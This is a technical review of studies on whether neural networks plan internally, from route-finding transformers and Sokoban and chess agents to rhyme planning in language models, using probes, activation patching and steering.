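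The models seem to store the two links separately and combine them only when a question requires it, rather than working out Carol's place relative to Alice as they read and storing it with Carol's name. Qin and colleagues tested this with a second prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother instead of her daughter. They moved the activations for that prompt's second sentence into the first prompt. If those activations had contained Carol's place relative to Alice, the answer should have changed to fit the second prompt, but in most cases it didn't. Some of the family-tree questions were exceptions, and the researchers don't know why.

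They compare this process to model-based planning. It also resembles what a learner needs to pass a transition revaluation test, since changing one stored link changes every answer that depends on it. The comparison is limited because the links had no probabilities and the models didn't have to choose between actions or weigh rewards.

Another intervention shows that the links a model stores can contradict each other. When the researchers replaced a small part of what a model had stored about Alice, it named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter.

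### Agents that learn both to predict and to act

Further training can also teach a model to predict what its actions will do. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment. The model writes out a thought before each action, so its success doesn't show what a single forward pass can do. The study is still useful here because the researchers trained prediction and action separately.

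| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Predicting the next observation | 32.7% |
| Completing tasks | 78.3% |
| Predicting first, then completing tasks | 84.4% |

The prediction training rewarded the model when its description of the next observation was close in meaning to the real observation. A model trained instead to reproduce the exact text reached only 60.8% after later training on tasks, worse than a model with no prediction training.

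Training on tasks alone made the model much better at acting but worse at predicting the next observation. For this measurement, the model predicted directly, without writing a thought first. Agents that had learned to predict before training on tasks kept most of that ability.

Xu and colleagues also compared how prediction training and task training had changed the model's weights. The two sets of changes responded to many of the same features in the activations, but their effects went in nearly separate directions. This may be why learning to act didn't erase what the model had learned about its environment, but the comparison doesn't show that the agent uses its predictions when it chooses. Agents with prediction training also visited more distinct states per task (9.7, compared with 8.1 after training on tasks alone), so some of their advantage may have come from exploring more.

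## Route-finding in one forward pass

Researchers who put a graph in a large language model's prompt have to look for the model's representation of it among everything else the model has learned. A cleaner approach is to train a small transformer from scratch on routes through a single graph. They then know every link the network could have learned, and the links can only be in its weights because the prompt contains none of them.

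### How next-step training stores a map

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *ALPINE*. (They are a different group from the one that trained a recurrent network on the two-step task.) Each training sequence gives a start, a target and then a valid route, so "B D B C D" means the route from B to D goes through C. At test time the network receives only a new start and target, and it generates the route one node at a time, with one forward pass per node.

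Two tables are enough to solve this task. In the adjacency matrix, A(i,k) is 1 if a direct link goes from node i to node k. In the reachability matrix, R(t,k) is 1 if some route leads from k to the target t. A program at node i stays on a route to the target if it always moves to a node k for which A(i,k) and R(t,k) are both 1. Wang and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can imitate this program almost perfectly, if its activations are wide enough for the number of nodes.

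They then worked out what training would actually teach a simplified network of this kind. It scores each candidate k for the next node by adding two numbers:

score(k) = W₁(i,k) + W₂(t,k)

Here i is the current node, t is the target, and k is a candidate for the next node. W₁ comes from the feedforward weights, and W₂ comes from an attention head that attends only to the target. If the training routes pass through i but never step from there to k, training keeps lowering W₁(i,k). Training also keeps lowering W₂(t,k) if k is never the next node on a route to t. W₁ therefore comes to store the links that appear in the training data, and W₂ comes to store which targets the data shows to be reachable from each node.

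Suppose a graph has five nodes and four one-way links: A→B, A→E, B→C and C→D. The training routes are A→B, A→E and B→C→D. If a learned entry counts as 1 and a missing one as 0, the candidates score as follows:

| Next node | At B, going to D | At A, going to D |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| C | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| D | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| E | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

At B, the network picks C, which is both a neighbour of B and a known step towards D. At A, the only valid choice is B, but all four candidates tie. B and E are neighbours of A, and nothing favours B over E. C and D have entries for the target but no link from A.

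The training data contain every link on the route from A to D, as well as a trip from B to D. But that trip started at B, so the network never had to predict B as the next step towards D. Wang and colleagues point out that next-step training doesn't train a network to fill such gaps. The training error is lowest when the predictions match how often each node came next in the data, so adding reachability that the data don't show would raise the error.

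Ordinary transformers trained on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes behaved much as this analysis predicts. Their attention went almost entirely to the target. In the 100-node graph, the large entries in the first table matched the real links. The second table was incomplete, because nodes that could reach a target only by a route missing from the data had almost the same weights as nodes that couldn't reach it at all. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier networks were over 90% accurate when the start or one of its neighbours had an entry for the target, and about 60% accurate when the nearest such node was two steps away, as in the trip from A to D. Networks with six layers and six heads had the same difficulty.

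The first table is a transition model in which every probability is 0 or 1. The second is closer to a successor representation, since it stores where each node eventually leads but not the steps in between. The network combines the two when it chooses, which comes close to model-based choice. However, a planner would work out from the links that B leads to D, whereas this network must already have that stored. If someone removed the link from C to D and corrected that entry in the first table, the second would still favour C on trips to D.

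### Filling the gaps

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to predict both the next node and the one after it. The networks still generated routes one node at a time. During training, a third table converts the scores for the next node into scores for the one after it, and this table also comes to store the graph's links.

Suppose another training route to D reaches C on its second step. If the network gives C too low a probability at that step, the correction raises the scores of all nodes that the third table links to C, including B. B then gains an entry for D, which would break the tie at A. The correction can also create false links, because it makes B look like a neighbour of the node where the other route began. Zhong and colleagues report that the benefit outweighed this harm in their experiments.

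Reinforcement learning can fill gaps in another way, because the network tries routes that are not in its training data. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) begins with policy gradient, the basis of the methods that developers commonly use on language models. It proves that when only complete, correct routes earn a reward, each update is equivalent to ordinary training on the correct routes the network has just produced. Exploration improved accuracy on new pairs, but the network gradually settled on a single route for each pair, even where several were correct, and its accuracy on new pairs eventually began to fall.

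Q-learning failed almost completely when the reward depended only on the finished route. It worked much better when the network gained a point for reaching the target and lost one for each step along a link that didn't exist. If the network keeps trying every option, its scores then converge to

score(k) = A(i,k) + R(t,k) − 1

where A and R are the true tables, not just the parts that appear in the data. On the trip from A to D, B now scores 1 and every other node scores 0. A model-free algorithm can therefore write a complete map into a network's weights. It had a good deal of help here, since the penalty for impossible steps directly teaches the network which links exist.

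Even next-step training doesn't always leave the gaps that Wang and colleagues found. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on a large graph in which many branches of equal length lead out from one root. The training data included every link separately, in both directions, and complete routes to some of the branch ends. The transformer then successfully produced routes to the other ends, even on massive graphs.

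Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the network had arranged its embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the nodes, to reflect distances in the graph, even between nodes that never occurred together in training. The network could then choose the first step by moving in the right direction. If it had stored the links as a simple lookup table, it would have needed to chain many lookups before naming the first node, with no training signal for the steps in between. The data and networks in this study differ in several ways from those of *ALPINE*, so it's not obvious which difference allowed the network to combine links it had learned separately.

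### Seeing the end of the branch

The task is much harder when each prompt contains a new graph. The usual test is the star graph, which Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central node, and the target is at the end of one. The prompt lists the links in random order, then the start and the target. Nothing near the centre indicates which branch is correct, so a network can do better than guessing only by connecting the target to the first node of its branch.

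Networks trained to write out the whole route tend to learn a shortcut. During training, they predict each node after seeing the correct earlier nodes. After the first step, every node has only one onward link, so the network learns to follow the links without considering the target, and it guesses the first step. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a network trained this way on two branches of five nodes stayed at 50% accuracy however much data it had. A network trained to predict two nodes at a time reached 100% with half a million examples.

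In a two-layer network analysed on a smaller graph, the first layer attends to the target, and the second finds the node that links to it. The network works backwards from the goal, which is easier than following every branch outwards. An eight-layer network showed similar attention patterns.

But predicting extra nodes isn't always enough. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), networks trained to predict four tokens at a time failed on a graph with five branches of length five. Only a network trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved it.

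### How far ahead models learned to look

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the shortcut by asking only for the first node. They varied the number of branches from two to ten, and they also varied the depth, the number of nodes on each branch after the centre. They left out depth two, where the answer is the node linked to the target and a network can find it by matching patterns in the prompt.

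The node labels were random. Each model trained on graphs of a single size, so it couldn't build up from easy cases to hard ones, and it received no guidance about the intermediate steps. Xu and colleagues counted a depth as solved if the model did significantly better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

| Model | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch (1.6 million parameters) | 3 |
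| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, examples in the prompt only | 7 |

The small transformer was no better at depth four with 32 layers than with eight. Larger models handled more branches easily, but a huge increase in size added only two steps of depth. The newest model in the study was GPT-5.4, from March 2026, which the researchers tested with its written reasoning switched off. They couldn't fine-tune it, so a depth of seven may understate what it could learn.

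The models have more trouble finding the method than carrying it out. Models fine-tuned on graphs of depth six or more never did better than guessing, yet the best models trained at depth five could solve graphs up to depth eight. When they failed on deeper graphs, they often named a node too far along the correct branch. This accounted for 95% of Qwen 2.5 7B's errors, apparently because it traced the route back from the target and stopped too early. When the small transformer succeeded, its attention also concentrated on the correct branch, although the researchers did not test this explanation by changing the activations.

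Models trained in other ways can search much deeper. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues (2025), in which small transformers trained on a mix of shallow and deep graphs could look at least 15 steps ahead in one pass. When Xu and colleagues taught a model to write out the backward search, it solved problems of depth 20 after only 20 training updates.

The limits in the table also look somewhat accidental. At depth five, GPT-4o solved graphs with two, three, five and ten branches but not four, while Qwen 3 32B solved only those with four and five. It seems more likely that the models learn the method on some training runs and not on others, since real limits on what they can compute would hardly produce this pattern. GPT-4o also had only 100 training examples for each graph size, though Xu and colleagues report that more data did not help the open models.

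The two-step task is far below this ceiling. But simple pattern matching can also solve a task this shallow, so success on it is only weak evidence that a model can search.

### Later steps and routes not taken

If a network works out a whole route before naming its first node, its activations at that moment should contain information about the later nodes. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested this without training probes for particular facts. They used a second network to compress the activations from the prompt into one of a limited number of codes, and did the same for the activations from which the model predicts each later token. They then measured the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

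I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

In transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's activations were informative mainly about the next few tokens. The mutual information between these activations and later tokens fell to about a fifth of its initial value by ten tokens ahead. In route-finding, it stayed high along the whole route. On short routes with two nodes between start and goal, it was higher for the second node than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues think the network may work backwards from the goal, which would fit the results on star graphs.

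They also gave the networks graphs with two correct routes and a decoy. When a network had chosen one correct route, they compared how much its earlier activations revealed about the other correct route and about the decoy:

| Training | Routes | Ratio of information, unused route to decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Short | 7.60 | 92% |
| Several tokens | Short | 6.29 | 88% |
| Next token | Long | 1.45 | 60% |
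| Several tokens | Long | 1.82 | 85% |

The prompt contained the links of all three routes, so copying it wouldn't obviously favour the unused route over the decoy. The network seems to have encoded that the unused route also connects the start to the goal. But this doesn't show that it compared the two correct routes before choosing, because a network that traces every link back from the goal would find both without comparing them. The researchers also did not alter the activations to see whether the choice would change.

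### Directions without a coherent street map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions, such as "north" or "east", between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some random variation in street lengths, and a third from random walks.

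All three networks did well on the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. A linear probe recovered the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

Legal moves are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column has room for 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board. Two positions can also allow the same next moves and differ in what they allow only many moves later.

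Their own tests therefore compare longer continuations. In the compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes lead to different situations, and the network should accept a continuation that is possible after only one route only when it follows that route. The researchers also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a valid route to the destination.

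| Measure | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% chance | 0% | 97% |

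The network trained on shortest routes handled detours poorly. Its training sequences averaged about 41 tokens, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn should produce at least one detour on roughly a third of trips. About 31% of trips failed, so a single detour was apparently often enough to make the network fail. A planner with a map would work out a new route from its current position.

The low distinction score is weaker evidence against this network than it seems. The researchers counted a continuation as accepted only if the network gave each turn a probability above 1%. A network trained on shortest routes should give a legal but wasteful turn a very low probability, even if it represents the street accurately. This doesn't explain the compression score, because the best way onward from an intersection is the same however the taxi got there.

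Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. The result included streets that ran in impossible directions and passed above other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct directions at the network's own error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Occasional slips in using a correct map therefore don't fully explain the network's mistakes. Yet the same network coped with detours on almost every trip, even when half its turns were random. A network with an incoherent map is therefore not always fragile, and varied training seems to matter a great deal. Similarly, a transformer trained on randomly generated Othello games coped with forced changes of move, while one trained on championship games did not.

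*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by Vafa and a partly different team, tests what a network assumes when it learns something new. The team fine-tuned trained networks on many small, made-up tasks in which the correct answer depended only on the true state, such as the position on an Othello board. A network that organises its knowledge around the board should give the same answer for any two games that lead to the same position, and should usually be able to give different answers for different positions.

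| Transformer on Othello tasks | Same position, same answer | Different positions, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained on Othello games | 0.70 | 0.62 |

A perfect score on both measures is 1. About 90% or more of the transformer's top predictions were legal moves, but training on 20 million games had made it no better at treating identical positions alike and worse at telling different ones apart. Similarly, a transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

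The Othello networks tended to err by treating different positions as alike if both allowed the same next moves. A network fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got it wrong but still produced one with the correct set of legal moves. Next-move training had taught it mainly the distinctions that matter for the next move, but a planner also needs those that matter several moves later.

This test measures what a network learns easily, which isn't quite what it uses in a forward pass. Fine-tuning may not draw on the internal representation of the board that Othello networks use to predict moves.

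## Look-ahead in networks that play Sokoban and chess

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Representing only what matters for the next move, as the Othello networks mostly did, would therefore not be enough.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban with a model-free algorithm, as other researchers had done with the two-step task. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move, so it has more time to form a plan than a single forward pass allows. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, although it had no component for simulating moves. I2A, an agent built with one,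 solved 84% in the same tests.

### Planning as a mechanism or as an effect

Many definitions of planning require a particular mechanism, explicit look-ahead using a model of the environment. Guez and colleagues ask how to classify a network that has learned from examples to imitate a planner that works this way almost perfectly. The network would have the planner's foresight but perhaps not its mechanism. They define planning by its effects, whereas Da Pelo and colleagues' objection to Centaur depends on the mechanism.

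On this definition, a planner should handle new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute. The Sokoban network did all three. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, while the gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points. It could handle seven boxes with little loss in performance, though it had trained with four. When the researchers made it wait for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

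The benefit from waiting is the hardest of these results to explain by stored responses, because the board doesn't change while the agent waits. But a network that kept improving a rough guess with rules of thumb would benefit too, so these tests can't show which mechanism the network uses.

### Reading and changing the network's plans

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Their definition doesn't require a separate model of the environment.

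Researchers trained probes on the activations of a network that plays Sokoban. For each square of the grid, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The probes did far better than similar ones that used the board itself, and their predictions for the whole grid usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

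These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets as the network ran. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the network ran through its layers 15 more times, and the probes predicted the agent's later moves more accurately.

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without interference, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its direction for the right first move to the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. The table compares the probes' directions with random ones of similar size:

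| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely, but the probes' directions worked much better on average. The researchers specified only the start of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest.

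### Evaluation or a stored intention

Much of this would also be true of a network that only stored an intention. If its activations encoded "push this box right next", a probe could read that intention and an intervention could change it. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes mainly from how it revises them.

In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor, the shortest way to a target. The box would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few runs through the layers, the plan changed to a longer route that avoided this. In other levels, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall partway through an episode, the network planned a route around it. Adding the wall resembles a transition revaluation, because a push that used to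 work no longer does. However, the network doesn't have to remember the change, since the wall appears in its input.

These examples come from levels the researchers designed by hand, and they don't show how often the network makes such corrections. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on standard hard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49% of the time. The figure was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked.

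Some of the failed interventions suggest that the network is sensitive to consequences and isn't just carrying out a fixed intention. It tended to resist changes that would have trapped a box against a wall, and when the researchers stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

The agent also sometimes walked in a circle before touching any box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it started to circle, and they improved faster than at comparable moments in other episodes. When the researchers made it wait six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The agent had apparently learned to delay until it had a better plan.

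But Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of how good each plan was. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

### A transition model in the weights

A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), gives the most direct answer to whether it has a transition model. The study found that the network stores its plans in grids of activations, each representing one direction. A high value on a square in the "right" grid means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

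Suppose a box is on square 1 of a row and its target is on square 4. The network starts with a high value on square 1 in the "right" grid. Its weights then raise the value on square 2, because pushing the box right from square 1 moves it there, and then the value on square 3. Other weights extend the route backwards from the target, and the two parts meet. If there is a wall on square 3, the network puts a negative value there. The same weights carry this negative value back along the route and cancel the route, so another can replace it.

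The weights therefore encode how each push changes a box's position, and Taufeeque and colleagues call them "part of a learned transition model". The network also depends on the grids that hold its plans. Erasing what 37 of these grids had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 41%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 grids that hold no plans. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained separately.

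When two routes are possible, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The activations work somewhat like values, because targets raise them and obstacles lower them, but they don't reflect the penalty for each step. The network usually chooses shorter routes, but only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network therefore evaluates consequences in a limited way, rejecting routes that fail and favouring those that connect first, without adding up the reward each would bring.

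### Chess in a single forward pass

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in one forward pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier version, so it closely resembles the imitator that Guez and colleagues imagined.

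Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

The researchers made a small change to each position that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time, and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. In layer 10, patching the square the player would move to on their next turn after the current one (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares that were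 neither part of the change nor the destination of either move, the most influential in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the later move's square to the current move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, zeroing the single attention weight for this connection lowered the log odds by over 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

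Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. In puzzles longer than three moves, counting both players' moves, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of the square where it would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. This is the closest Leela comes to using a transition model, because the heads connect a square that the piece has not yet reached with the squares it could attack from there.

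A probe that received the destination of the current move could predict the destination of the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Leela had solved all the puzzles, and each had one clear best line, so the 92% figure doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move had only a weak effect, and the results depended heavily on the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square of the first move, as in the knight example. When all three moves went to different squares, patching any single head made little difference.

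In both studies, patching the square of the opponent's reply had little effect when it differed from the squares of the player's own moves. This is surprising if the network plans, because the reply determines the position from which the player continues. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be obvious. Cruz could decode the replies from the activations with probes, so the network may use them in a way that patching one square doesn't reveal.

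Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. Later moves in each line therefore seem to affect the choice between them. This is better evidence that Leela compares consequences than the tests on a single line provided. Cruz still could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. A network trained on enough games might recognise a familiar sacrifice and its usual follow-up without working out the moves in between.

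### Look-ahead that doesn't determine the move

Leela can also represent a winning line and then choose another move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output step to the activations after each layer to see which move the network favoured at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not.

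The three tests that Jenner and colleagues used gave similar results on these puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles that Leela solved. About 87% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, while the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers shifted the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

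Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a similar case in a newer Leela network. In a position with a checkmate in one move, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. By changing individual features, they traced the mating move's lower probability to excessive weight on defence. They also found that the network processes its candidate moves largely in parallel.

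These cases make behavioural tests such as the two-step task harder to interpret. A network could compute where each option leads and still choose as a model-free learner would, if its later layers favoured repeating whichever choice had just been rewarded.

### Help from the design and the fixed rules

The Sokoban and chess networks represent the consequences of possible moves and use them to choose one, although neither network has a separate component that predicts the next state. Their designers did build some of each game's structure into the networks. The Sokoban network applies the same weights to every square and its neighbours, which suits Sokoban because each push moves a box by one square. A recurrent network without this grid structure solved only 74% of levels. Leela's input specifies which squares some type of piece could reach from each square in one move, and the program excludes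 illegal moves from the output.

The networks also trained extensively on games whose rules never changed. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied trained on 250 million moves, so it had ample opportunity to store the effects of a push in its weights. Centaur has no fixed pairing of ships and planets to store. A push in Sokoban also has only one possible result, so the network doesn't have to account for both common and rare outcomes.

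## Choosing a rhyme or a noun before writing it

The Sokoban and chess networks were each trained on a single game. Much of the evidence that general language models look ahead comes from rhyming couplets. The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the first line and make sense after the words before it. A model could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could choose a rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

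### The rabbit couplet

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyming word in advance and writes the line to end on it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers studied its activations with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates a network's feedforward layers using a set of features (30 million in this case). Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token after the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

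TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the line ended in "jaguar" when the researchers suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it", and in "habit" when they suppressed only "rabbit". In the second case, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line had also changed, from "like a starving", which suits an animal, to "a powerful", which suits a habit.

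The researchers also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at one position in the prompt at a time. This affected the line's ending only at the newline. In a test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. In *Planning or Improvisation*, Jacopin (2026) also points out that the study gives no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, and that nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it on the same model.

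Anthropic has since described a similar case in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that turns an activation into a written description. At the end of a couplet's first line, the description mentioned an intention to end the second line with "rabbit". Such a description only reads out information, as a probe does, but the method can also turn text back into activations, so researchers can use it to intervene. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of the method, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The second line then ended in "mouse" about half the time.

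### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning inside a network by what a representation causes. A model plans for a word if it has a representation of that word that meets two conditions:

- It causes the model to write the word later, at least two tokens ahead (forward planning).
- It causes the model to write earlier text that prepares for the word (backward planning).

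Predicting a later word from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model planned that word. A probe could easily predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but that model has nothing to plan.

The second condition excludes some cases that meet the first. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so it retrieved the answer early without using it to choose the word in between.

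The choice between "a" and "an" can meet both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen gave models an example about a biologist, followed by "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and "an" is correct only because "accountant" comes next.

Ordinary next-token training gives a model a reason to prepare for the noun here. If the next word is certain to be an article, then

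P("an") = Σ P(w), summed over the possible answers w that begin with a vowel sound

Suppose the likely answers are "accountant" (60%), "bookkeeper" (30%) and "auditor" (10%). The best prediction gives "an" a probability of 70%. A model could memorise some cases, but in general it needs some information about the noun before it can predict the article well.

The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Only the 14B model did as well with "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". In a similar task, models had to write "is" or "are" before a number they had worked out. Some of the smaller models could calculate the answer but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

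In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. They activated other features that promote "a" or "an", and these raised the probability of "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set the planned word's features to zero, the models did worse on sentences that needed "an". When they multiplied those features by five in cases a model had got wrong, the model did much better, while boosting random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", perhaps because "a" is more common and models write it by default.

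When Hanna and Ameisen changed the "accountant" feature again but held the network's other features fixed, the effect on "an" was much weaker, so much of the feature's influence must pass through other features. The simpler explanation, that the feature adds directly to the score for "an" because the two words often occur together, therefore accounts for only part of the effect. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but Hanna and Ameisen think this is unlikely because they found the same kind of planning before "is 1", which is not a fixed expression.

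### Rhymes in Qwen-3

The same models did much less planning when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the 14B model produced a rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and made the model attend to the end of the first line, which brought in the sound it had to rhyme with.

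To change the rhyme, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition.

For the second condition, they removed the last word from the lines written under this intervention and let the model choose it again, still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for the new rhyme, these lines should have led to it more often than the original lines did, but they didn't. The intervention had changed the middle of the lines, apparently without making the new rhyme more likely.

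There were some exceptions over short distances. In a small minority of couplets, the 14B model had a feature for a word before it wrote the phrase ending in that word, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers added such features while models were writing stories, the models sometimes produced a whole phrase that suited the word, and larger models did so more often. The results were sensitive to how strongly the researchers added the features.

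### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the Plan*. They found evidence of planning in all 23 models they tested, though it was weaker in the smallest. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Their method needs no transcoder. They took 85 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds and averaged the activations at one position near the end of the line. The steering vector for changing one sound to another was

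v = 1.5 × (average for the new sound − average for the old sound)

They added it at a single token while the model read a new first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

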